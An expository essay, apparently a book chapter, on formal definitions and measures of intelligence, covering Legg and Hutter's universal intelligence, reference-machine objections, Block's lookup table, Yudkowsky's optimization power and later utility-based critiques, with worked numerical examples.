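To define exactly what it means to achieve goals in many environments, Legg and Hutter first needed a way to tell an agent its goal. A tester can explain a task to a person but not to a dog, so dog trainers use treats. Similarly, each of Legg and Hutter's environments sends the agent a reward, a number from 0 to 1, along with the agent's other observations. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so an agent that pursues something else will score badly however well it succeeds.

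An agent, written *π*, is any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, written *μ*, is a rule that produces the next observation and reward based on the same history. Both rules may involve chance. The definition doesn't limit how the agent works inside, so it could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round. The agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result, and an agent that notices this and switches to two will earn more. The goal is part of the environment,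 since the environment determines what earns a reward. The same coins would make a different environment if they paid out for wrong guesses.

If we compare agents by their total reward, the ranking can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a stopping point, so they allowed only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent continues. Such an environment might give most of its reward early, which favours quick learners, or give it late.

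*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* receives in environment *μ*, averaged over chance outcomes. It lies between 0 and 1.

### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many environments and infinitely many equal weights do not add up to a finite total. They gave simple environments more weight than complicated ones, based on Occam's razor, the principle that when several explanations fit the evidence, one should prefer the simplest.

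Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1 to 4, and then 58. Someone who answers 58 has chosen a pattern that fits the evidence but is needlessly complicated. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so a measure that gives those environments more weight favours agents that use Occam's razor.

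An environment's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*μ*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas no program for a typical series of coin tosses is much shorter than the series itself. Since each extra bit has two possible values, Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every additional bit, so the weight is 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). If one environment's program is 20 bits longer than another's, which is less than three letters of text take up, it counts for about a millionth as much.

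An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(*π*), is its expected reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over all the environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

An example with three environments shows how much the weights matter. The environments have complexities of 2, 4 and 7 bits to keep the arithmetic easy, though real programs are far longer.

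| Environment | *K* | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| Maze | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| Card game | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Total | | | | | 0.232 | 0.163 |

Agent B is far better at the maze and the card game, but agent A has the higher universal intelligence because the coin game has four times the weight of the maze and 32 times that of the card game.

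The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity gives it a low weight, even though every agent succeeds in it.

They checked the formula against several simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess is too complex to have much weight in the formula. A simple learning program scores higher. It records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. A version that remembers two rounds can also learn to alternate between "up" and "down" if only a change of action is rewarded. A version that looks two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide,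 which gives no reward on the way up and a large one on the way down. A program that looks only one step ahead would stay at the bottom, where it gets a small steady reward.

AIXI ranks highest. It is an imaginary agent that Hutter had devised earlier, and no computer could run it. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

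Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank on their measure. They pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and wondered whether some learning programs might score higher than people. If they did, someone who uses Carnap's criteria would have to count that against the definition's similarity to ordinary use.

### A different reference machine

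The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for mazes could describe a maze in a few bits, while a language without one would need pages. Legg and Hutter measure length on a chosen reference machine, a simple idealised computer that can run any program.

In the example, another reference machine might give the coin game a complexity of 4 and the maze a complexity of 2. The agents and the games are the same, but B now leads by about 0.257 to 0.082.

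Kolmogorov complexity limits this problem because any reference machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a file of a million bits. But universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with the shortest programs, and the weights depend on length through powers of two, so a change of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machines were simple.

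Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without some such restriction the order can change almost completely. Suppose that AIXI, designed for one reference machine, would begin by moving left. They construct an environment in which an agent that moves left first gets no reward from then on, while any other first move brings the maximum reward forever. They then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and every other computable environment some of the rest. On the second machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

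They can make an idle agent look highly intelligent in a similar way. They take an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent acts. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the idle agent's score can be as close as they like to the highest possible. The same construction works for any policy that a computer can follow.

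Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. Their proofs therefore do not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank agents very differently. But no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines could simulate each other, and found that the averages he was looking for do not exist. Requiring short translators does not solve the problem either, because their length depends on yet another machine that somebody must choose. The requirement might not even exclude the machine that favours idleness, because Leike and Hutter calculate that the translator for such a machine grows with the length of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy.

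The AI system that outscores its rivals at both programming and writing ranks first whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has this advantage over another when the tests include every computable environment. If two agents behave differently, there is a point where they would choose different actions. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that leads both agents to that point and rewards only the choice that the supposedly worse agent makes. Every agent therefore outscores each of its rivals in at least one environment. Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple agents also depends on the weights, since in some environments an agent scores lower if it remembers two rounds or looks ahead.

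Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective. That is true if the reference machine is left unspecified. Once testers agree on a machine, every agent has a definite score that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. Testers must still judge whether the environments that are simple relative to that machine are the right basis for measuring intelligence, which is another form of the question of weights.

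### Choosing the goals deliberately

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, responded with a variant of the formula that makes the choice of weights explicit, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). Goertzel (2021) explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that the variant weights goals and environments separately. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal is part of the environment, so a kitchen with a reward for setting the table and the same kitchen with a reward for breaking the plates are two environments. A program for either would be about equally long, so the two environments would get similar weights.

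Goertzel uses one weight, *ν*(*μ*), for each environment and another, *γ*(*g*, *μ*), for each goal *g* in that environment. Leaving out a term for how long it makes sense to pursue each goal, his measure is

Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*)

A tester of household robots could give kitchens a high weight and coal mines a low one, and within kitchens give setting the table far more weight than breaking plates. The resulting score measures how intelligent a robot is for household purposes. This measure suits James's example better than Legg and Hutter's formula does, because an observer can keep Romeo's goal fixed while changing the walls. Goertzel also has a version that accounts for the computing resources an agent uses.

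Goertzel measures breadth separately from success. He turns an agent's scores into shares of their total and calculates the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose there are four equally weighted tasks. An agent that scores 0.1 on each has four equal shares, which give the highest possible entropy, 2 bits. An agent that scores 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on the other three has a breadth of only about 1.2 bits, though it does at least as well on every task. Breadth is therefore informative only alongside a measure of success. Goertzel doubts that any number, or even any list of numbers, can capture intelligence as a whole, and he treats success at goals as one aspect of it.

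In *The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 preprint, Majumdar argues that nobody can avoid choosing weights. He treats artificial general intelligence as a set of conditions, such as doing well on a broad range of tasks and learning from one task to do better on another. Whether a system meets them depends on the tasks, how often each comes up, how a tester scores them and what resources the system may use. In his view, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't specify these things.

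Whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks it faces. If a system does better at one task than at another, and the pass mark lies between its two scores, it passes when only the first task comes up and fails when only the second does. Requiring success under every possible mix would mean judging each system by its worst task, because one possible mix consists entirely of that task. The machine that proves theorems but miscounts forks would then be judged on how well it counts forks.

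Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its status as AGI. His theorem does not support this. A small change is enough only if the system is already close to the threshold. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks and currently succeeds on all of them. To make it fail, one has to replace more than 5 per cent of the tasks with ones it cannot do. If it already fails 4 per cent of the time, replacing just over 1 per cent is enough.

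His general point is correct, but it does not refute Legg and Hutter, because their weights specify a mix of tasks. They give a similar answer to critics who say that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out universal intelligence, pointing out that the theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely and their formula does not. It remains unclear why performance on that particular mix should matter. Legg and Hutter can argue that it favours no species or culture, but a hospital or a household has more reason to use weights based on its own work, as in Goertzel's version.

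### Tests based on the formula

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. To find the shortest program for an environment, one would have to check all the shorter programs, but some run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although they can only check for some of them. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

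The simplest way to approximate the formula is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with something a computer can calculate. One candidate, Levin complexity, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps has a Levin complexity of about 40, since a million is roughly 2²⁰. Programs that run forever no longer prevent the calculation, because a program's complexity rises with its running time.

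The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin complexity to grade letter puzzles. In his C-test, the series *a, d, g, j* (next letter *m*) has a complexity of 9, and *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* (next letter *g*) has a complexity of 12. He tried the test on people, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. They object that someone solving a puzzle only watches a pattern, whereas an agent in the world also has to act.

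In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that uses interactive environments. The tester can stop it at any time and still get a score. The tasks become harder or easier depending on how well the agent does, and rewards can be negative or positive, so acting at random earns about zero on average. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). People and a basic learning program moved around a small set of cells to collect rewards, and their scores were similar. The program could do almost nothing else, so either the environments were too simple or the test left out much of what makes people intelligent.

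Legg and Joel Veness avoided calculating complexity in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2013) by generating environments from random programs in a very small programming language. If each bit is chosen by a fair coin toss, a particular program of *n* bits turns up with probability 2^(−*n*). Short programs therefore appear more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards already includes the weights. Legg and Veness tested several learning programs this way, and these ranked much as researchers would have expected, with a scaled-down version of AIXI above the simpler learners. This is encouraging, but all the agents came from the same branch of AI and the test used one reference machine, so it gives little indication of how the measure would rank a chess program, a language model and a person.

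### The machine with a list of answers

All these measures depend only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior alone can never be enough to judge whether an agent is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. The judge could not tell the machine from an intelligent person, but Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

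Leike and Hutter prove that the same trick works for universal intelligence, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. If each reward counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, rewards after the first 90 steps carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight. One could therefore list in a table what AIXI would do in every possible situation during those 90 steps, and have the machine follow the table and then act arbitrarily. Its score would be within 0.01 of AIXI's. A longer table can make the gap as small as one likes.

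Legg and Hutter accept this. They call their approach "unabashedly functional", meaning that they care about what an agent can do, not how. A machine with a very high score can succeed in a huge range of environments, and for them it makes no difference whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give the same answer to John Searle, who argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. Their formula already takes understanding into account wherever it affects performance, and if it never does, they see no practical reason to care.

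This reply is convincing for someone who wants to know what a machine will do, but less convincing as an account of the ordinary concept. Most people would stop calling a chess player intelligent if they learned that the player was reading moves from a list, even if the moves were just as good. Block's example shows that intelligent behaviour is different from intelligence, but not that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in practice. If an agent can make a thousand different observations at each step, a table for 90 steps needs about 10²⁷⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that does well in so many situations must be working out its answers in some other way.

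Small lookup tables are still a problem, since they can easily store the answers to a test with few possible questions. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want to judge systems only from the outside, but agree that a lookup table can be extremely skilled at a task without being intelligent. So they also give credit for learning (improving as new information arrives) and for choosing actions quickly.

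Requiring a system to learn does not exclude Block's machine. The table can list a different answer for every possible history, so the programmers can include mistakes at the start and better answers after each correction. From outside, it would look exactly like a machine that learns. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also depart from their own rule, because their formula compares a system's internal model of the world with the world itself. They admit that they do not know how to measure the formula's terms. Dowe has suggested requiring a system to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which a table of separate answers does not do. A tester could check this only by looking inside the machine or by limiting how much it can store.

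## How can the match between outcome and goal be scored?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment has its own rules for rewards, and the formula doesn't explain why one outcome should earn 0.9 and another 0.4. Testers have to score each outcome against its goal before they can add up an agent's results over many tasks.

Several proposals measure intelligence by the match between outcome and intention, though nobody seems to have used exactly those words. The American psychologist Lightner Witmer (1922), in *Intelligence? A Definition*, wanted to measure intelligence "by the successful outcome of performance" rather than by conventional standards. More recently, the blogger joeybream, in *Intelligence Is How Good You Are At Getting What You Want*, called people smart if they reliably get what they aim at. This includes someone who wants a PhD and buys one from a shady online university.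 Whether the purchase counts as a success depends on how the goal is stated. It succeeded completely if the buyer wanted a certificate to hang on the wall, but achieved nothing if they wanted to become a chemist.

### Pass marks, shares and distances

Once the goal is clear, the simplest score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A machine that has to set out six forks then gets 0 whether it sets out five or none.

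One could instead record the share of the target met, which gives the machine with five of the six forks 83 per cent. This works when the parts of a goal are useful separately, but not for a goal such as building a bridge, where a partial result has little use.

A third option is to measure the distance from the target, such as one fork or two degrees. But equal distances can have very different consequences. A dose of medicine that is slightly too high may be fatal, while one that is too low by the same amount does little harm. Distances in different units also can't be compared, so it is unclear whether a waiter who is one fork short has done better than a heating system that is two degrees off.

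All these scores also give credit for results that would have happened anyway. A heating system set to 20 degrees in a room already at 20 degrees gets full marks without doing anything.

### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a score that allows for this. The score, which he called optimization power, is meant to measure how small a target an agent hits within the space of everything that could have happened.

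To calculate it, one first ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst by the standard of the agent's goal. This is the preference ordering. One then needs the default distribution, the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or acts at random. From these one works out how likely it was, by default, that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would occur. Finally, one takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which gives an answer in bits:

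OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely by default, and the agent achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability of doing at least that well is 1/4, and the score is 2 bits.

| Outcome achieved | Default chance of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3.00 |
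| Second | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0.00 |

Each extra bit halves the probability. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the probabilities are often far smaller than that. For example, getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion shuffles.

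An agent that picks among the eight outcomes at random scores 1.09 bits on average, the mean of the last column. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the average rises to about 1.44. A positive score therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent did better than chance. A high score is harder to get by chance, because the default probability of scoring at least *n* bits is at most 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits.

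The score also can't be negative, so an agent that brings about the worst possible outcome gets 0. Alex Altair, who has tried to develop Yudkowsky's idea into a theory, deals with this by subtracting the score of the agent's starting state. Moving from the fourth-best outcome to the second-best then counts as 1 bit, and moving back counts as −1.

Yudkowsky added that highly optimized results are strong evidence that something was aiming at them, since they would otherwise be very surprising. A reader replied that this doesn't hold for every score. If we know that any optimizer in the area would manage at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance rarely produces it.

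Another attraction of bits is that scores for independent tasks add up, provided that only results at least as good on both tasks are counted. An agent that hits a one-in-four target and a separate one-in-eight target has done something with a probability of 1/32, so it scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits. If the goal allows one task to make up for the other, more results count as at least as good, and the score is lower. For example, suppose each task has eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7 points, and the goal is a high total. An agent that gets 6 on one task and 7 on the other has 13 points. Three of the 64 combinations do at least that well, so the score is about 4.4 bits instead of 5.

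### What would have happened anyway

The score of Chen's laundry robot depends heavily on the default distribution, even if the robot always brings in dry clothes and that is the best possible outcome. If the default is that the washing is left damp in the basket, the chance that it dries may be 1 in 100, and the robot scores 6.6 bits. If the default is a robot that hangs the clothes out and brings them in at random times, the chance might be 1 in 4, which gives 2 bits. If the robot's owner would have done the laundry herself, with a 90 per cent chance of success, the robot scores only 0.15 bits.

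These defaults suit different questions. The owner wants to know how much the robot adds to her household, while an engineer may want to know whether it does better than random movement. The choice matters less when both robots have the same task and each produces one definite outcome, because the better outcome can never score lower than the worse one under any default. But the default still determines how far apart the scores are, and when the tasks differ, as with laundry and chess, the ranking also depends on it.

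In the original proposal, Yudkowsky allowed the tester to count outcomes, which makes the score depend on how many bad outcomes there are. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, gave an example that he credited to Tim Tyler. An agent has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, although the task is no harder.

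Using real probabilities instead of counts helps, but someone has to work them out. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several of these measures, one commenter compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. Getting one in the desert takes more skill, and the measure can reflect this if tacos are less likely there by default. But the commenter objected that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem", because working out how likely a taco is in each place amounts to working out how hard it is to get one, which is what we wanted the measure for.

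The objection is too strong for simple cases. A tester can find out how often clothes dry by themselves without knowing anything about robots. The objection is more serious when the agent is hard to separate from its surroundings. Yudkowsky described being driven to an airport by a friend in a city he did not know. He could predict that they would arrive, but not which turns they would take. To score the friend, we might compare the friend with an imagined driver who turns at random at every junction. This requires removing the friend's skill from our picture of the city while keeping everything else, including other drivers, who would react to a car wandering around.

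Armstrong noticed a related difficulty, which is that a complete description of the final state of the world includes the agent. If the agent would never allow some outcome, then a world that contains both the agent and that outcome is impossible, and it is unclear what it means for the outcome to be likely "without the agent". He thought the answer was to describe outcomes coarsely, so that worlds with and without the agent could count as the same. For the laundry robot, that would mean recording only how wet the clothes are.

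### Rare, difficult and valuable outcomes

A result can be very unlikely by default and still be easy to get. Someone who chooses 100 digits and types them correctly has achieved one outcome out of 10¹⁰⁰, which scores about 332 bits. If a person's fortune were equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from zero to a trillion, ending up with a trillion would score only about 40 bits.

A commenter on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two problems. In one, a program has to find the number that gives a stated total when added to another number. In the other, it has to choose which parts of a long logical formula are true and which are false to make the whole formula true. If the problems are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, both solutions score the same number of bits. Yet a pocket calculator can solve the addition problem,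 while nobody knows a method that quickly solves every problem of the logical kind.

Yudkowsky had accepted in 2008 that his measure does not record effort. A problem that is hard for one kind of mind may be trivial for another, and people barely notice solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. He thought that measuring how impressive a solution is to a human would require a lot of information about humans. He also distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This answers the commenter, but the definition depends heavily on efficiency, which the number of bits does not measure.

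Armstrong himself complained that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. An AI system might find a solution that takes ten thousand more bits than the best human one and is only slightly better. He thought such a system would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that such a problem leaves little room for improvement. If half of all possible solutions are already 99 per cent as good as the best, 100 more bits can't improve the outcome much. Both points are right. The bits measure how selective the agent was, and measuring what difference it made requires another number.

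A drawback of Sternberg's account of successful intelligence was that a person could succeed easily by wanting very little. Optimization power largely avoids this, since an outcome that was likely anyway scores few bits. But it can give ambitious agents lower scores. Suppose two equally capable agents can each bring about a one-in-a-thousand result. One wants exactly that result and scores about 10 bits. The other wants only a rarer result that it cannot reach and regards everything else as equally bad, so it scores 0. Armstrong's example compares a system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet with the same system wanting to write one in the Andromeda galaxy.

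The score also credits an agent for results that come from its luck and wealth. Armstrong remarked that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and Patel (2026) makes a similar objection about Stalin in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

### What a ranking leaves out

A preference ordering shows that one outcome is better than another, but not by how much. Suppose a trader would by default have an equal chance of making 0, 99 or 100 pounds, and makes 99. The score is −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. If the possible profits were 0, 1 and 100 pounds and the trader made 1, the score would be the same, though the trader would have done much worse.

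The problem is more serious when an action has uncertain results. The natural way to score an action is to average the bits of its possible outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent and are equally likely by default. A safe action that always produces the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0, so a gamble with equal chances of each scores 0.79. The gamble scores higher than the safe action, although it is worth only 2 to the agent on average and the safe action is worth 3.

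*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that a ranking alone is not enough to compare agents whose results are uncertain. A ranking also doesn't specify when to judge the outcome. The laundry may be dry at noon and soaked by five o'clock. A tester can judge it at a fixed time, or use its best, worst or median state during the day, but can't average places in a ranking because they aren't amounts. Converting the places into bits makes averaging possible, but assumes that each bit matters equally to the agent. In the table of eight outcomes, the step from second to best is worth 1 bit and the step from worst to seventh only 0.19, but there is no reason to assume that the agent values the top step about five times as much as the bottom one.

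Altair defends rankings because many processes involve no choice between gambles. In natural selection, for instance, mutations arise at random and some survive. He uses "optimization" for any movement up an ordering, and thinks that only agents, which choose between uncertain results, need to know how much better one outcome is than another. This distinction is reasonable, but intelligence tests are mostly for agents.

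### Adding utilities

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the differences between the numbers show how much better one outcome is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. Utilities form an interval scale, so multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. A good measure of optimization should therefore give the same result after either change.

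An early suggestion from Altair fails this requirement. Its single-action form divides the gain in expected utility by the expected utility of doing nothing. An improvement from 10 to 12 therefore scores 0.2. If we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement goes from 100 to 102 and scores 0.02.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents a formula closer to Yudkowsky's. It replaces the default probability of outcomes at least as good as the actual one with those outcomes' share of the default expected utility, where utility is measured from the worst outcome. For the three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies 4/7 of the total, so achieving it scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change the score.

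But someone can change the score by adding an outcome that never happens, which a sensible measure should not allow. Suppose we add a disaster worth −1,000 to the list and give it a probability of zero. Measured from this new worst case, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, and the best supplies only about a third of the total. Its score rises to 1.58 bits, although the agent's situation and achievement have not changed. As the imaginary disaster gets worse, the differences between the real outcomes matter less and the score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's ranking gives, which is higher in this example. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims instead that a bad enough outcome can make the score as low as one likes, but that does not match the arithmetic.

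One reader suggested calculating the expected utility that an agent achieves, then the probability of doing at least that well by default. If default utilities follow a bell curve and the agent's expected utility is one standard deviation above the mean, that probability is about 0.16 and the score is about 2.7 bits. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and neither does including disasters that have no chance of happening. But an agent that doesn't change the expected utility still scores 1 bit, because half the default outcomes are at least that good.

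*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) connects utility with bits in another way. To describe the state of the world as briefly as possible on average, we give short codes to likely states and long codes to unlikely ones, using about −log₂ *q* bits for a state with probability *q*. Wentworth makes *q* proportional to 2 raised to the power of the state's utility, so the states an agent likes get the short codes.

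Suppose three states have utilities of 2, 1 and 1. Raising two to each utility gives 4, 2 and 2, and dividing by their total of 8 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The states' codes are then 1, 2 and 2 bits long, so a state with one more unit of utility has a code one bit shorter. An agent that raises expected utility therefore also shortens the expected description of the world in this code. Wentworth splits this shortening into two parts, making the world more predictable and making it resemble the one the agent wants.

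The equivalence is exact, but it does not provide a scale. If we double the utilities to 4, 2 and 2, the preferences stay the same, but the best state's code is now two bits shorter than the other codes instead of one. Each bit gained is one unit of utility gained, and the size of that unit is arbitrary.

### Six requirements and what they imply

In August 2023 the same researchers listed the properties they wanted in a measure that compares the default distribution with the results of an action. A small change in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them should not change the score. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero, and one that brings higher expected utility should always score more. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two actions should score the average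 of the two.

They then proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility itself, on a scale whose zero is the default. A simple example is

score = (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default) / (*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂))

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two fixed reference outcomes, *x*₁ being the better. If soaked clothes are worth 0 and dry clothes 100, and a robot raises the average from 30 to 65, it scores 35/100, or 0.35.

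They had hoped to find something as new and useful as Claude Shannon's measure of information. Their informal seventh requirement was that the measure be interesting and not behave strangely, and they considered the formula too dull to qualify. The formula does meet the six formal requirements, so the result is not strictly a proof of impossibility. A tester may even find the formula more useful than bits. It resembles the share of a target met, but counts only improvement on what would have happened anyway. The tester still has to choose the reference outcomes, because robots can be compared across tasks only if the gap between soaked and dry clothes is somehow equivalent to the gap between two other states.

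Each of the more interesting measures gives something up.

| Measure | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking | Small changes have small effects; zero for no gain; more for higher expected utility |
| Share of default utility | The same three, and an impossible outcome can change the score |
| Altair's proportional gain | Adding a constant changes nothing |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | A coin toss scores the average |

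Yudkowsky's measure can jump, for example, when two outcomes become equally good. If three outcomes are equally likely, the best one scores 1.58 bits when it is even slightly better than the second best, but only 0.58 bits when the two tie.

The last measure in the table comes from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency. It is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high as the agent's. Large changes that bring no benefit therefore score zero. The researchers measured the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. An agent that raises the chance of the good one to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits. If a coin toss decides whether the agent acts, the chance is 70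 per cent and the score is 0.13 bits, well below 0.37, the average of the scores for acting (0.74) and not acting (0).

Losing that property matters less than it may seem, since few people expect a half-hearted attempt to earn exactly half the credit. It is stranger that an agent gets an infinite score for guaranteeing a good outcome that would have happened half the time by default. Calculating the divergence in the opposite direction gives 1 bit, as in Yudkowsky's measure, so the definition of disturbance needs more thought.

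A reader of the 2023 proposals questioned two of the requirements. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Under the requirements, taking the job shows more optimization. But the robbery is harder to pull off, so it should score higher if optimization means bringing about something difficult. One of the researchers replied that perhaps we want to give credit only for useful results. The reader was measuring how hard a result is to achieve, while the researchers were measuring how good it is, a difference similar to Armstrong's distinction between hard solutions and good ones. The researchers' choice is more natural for measuring how well an outcome satisfies a goal.

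### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later gave a broader account of intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. They likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards particular outcomes. The stock market predicts company prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

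Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent. If we score her by the probability she gave to the weather that occurs, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.8, so the rule rewards exaggeration. If we instead use the base-2 logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast has the highest average score. It averages −0.72, a forecast of 90 per cent averages −0.79, and a forecast of certain rain scores negative infinity the first time it stays dry. Other rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm gives the same total whether one asks about rain and wind together or one after the other.

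This makes the scoring rule objective, but a tester who wants a single score still has to choose how many questions to ask about weather and how many about elections.

Steering involves more choice, because two equally skilled agents may have different goals. In their example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly. Suppose a careless waiter would bring one of the restaurant's eight pizzas at random, and pineapple is Bob's favourite and Alice's least favourite. The pineapple pizza then scores 3 bits for Bob and 0 for Alice.

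Both scores use the logarithm of a probability. A forecaster scores well if she gave a high probability to what happened, while an agent that steers scores well if what happened would have been unlikely without the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which they take to imply that an efficient agent behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function. The beliefs can be checked against reality, but the utilities are free to vary. They add that the two kinds of work mix in practice, since a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments and find stronger magnets.

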